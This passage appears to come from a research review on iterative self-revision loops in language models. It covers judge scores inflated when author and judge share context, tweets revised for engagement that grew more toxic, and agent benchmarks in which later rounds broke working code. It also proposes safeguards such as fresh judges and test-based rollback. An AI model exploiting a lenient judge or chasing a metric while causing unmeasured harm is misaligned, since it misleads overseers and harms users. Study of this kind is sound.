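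With GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge, the model's scores rose well above those of the human graders and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human graders also scored the later essays higher than the earlier ones.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge, being the same model, share weaknesses that the essays come to exploit. But a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the finished essay gave scores close to the human ones. The earlier conversation, rather than the essays alone, therefore seems to have inflated the judge's scores. Consistent with this, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones appeared when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different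 numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Having a fresh copy score each draft would be a simple safeguard, though the evidence comes from only 23 essays per condition.

A loop can also achieve its stated objective while causing harm that the score doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues describe concurrent work by a different group, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. With simulated users as judges, engagement rose, but the tweets also became more toxic. A better judge of engagement would not prevent this, because avoiding toxicity was not part of the objective.

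### Agents that revise their own work

An agent's mistakes can remain after the text that caused them is gone, because its actions change files and other systems. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tested this with long programming tasks over three rounds, giving agents feedback from each round before the next. It measured whether code that had failed its tests now passed, and whether code that had worked still did.

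The agents fixed more of the failing code in every round, with the largest gains in the second. The results for code that had already worked were mixed:

| Model | Working code preserved after round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 85% | 80% |

The two rates appear here again, since the last round repaired some code and broke some that had worked. All the figures are multiples of 5 percent, so each change could come from a single task in twenty. *LongCLI-Bench* suggests that agents make wider changes in the last round to solve the remaining hard cases.

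A growing context could also contribute, because it preserves an agent's mistakes as well as keeping a record of what it has tried. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, earlier errors in the context made new ones more likely, except in thinking models. Judges had a related problem in the essay experiment, where their scores drifted further from human scores when they shared more history with the author. To separate the effect of context from that of harder remaining cases, researchers could stop agents partway through a task and have them continue from the same files, once with the full history and once with only a short summary.

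Outside tests can limit the damage in either case. If the program reruns every test after each round and restores the last version whenever working code breaks, later rounds can't spoil anything the tests cover. This does not help with actions that the program cannot undo, such as sending an email.
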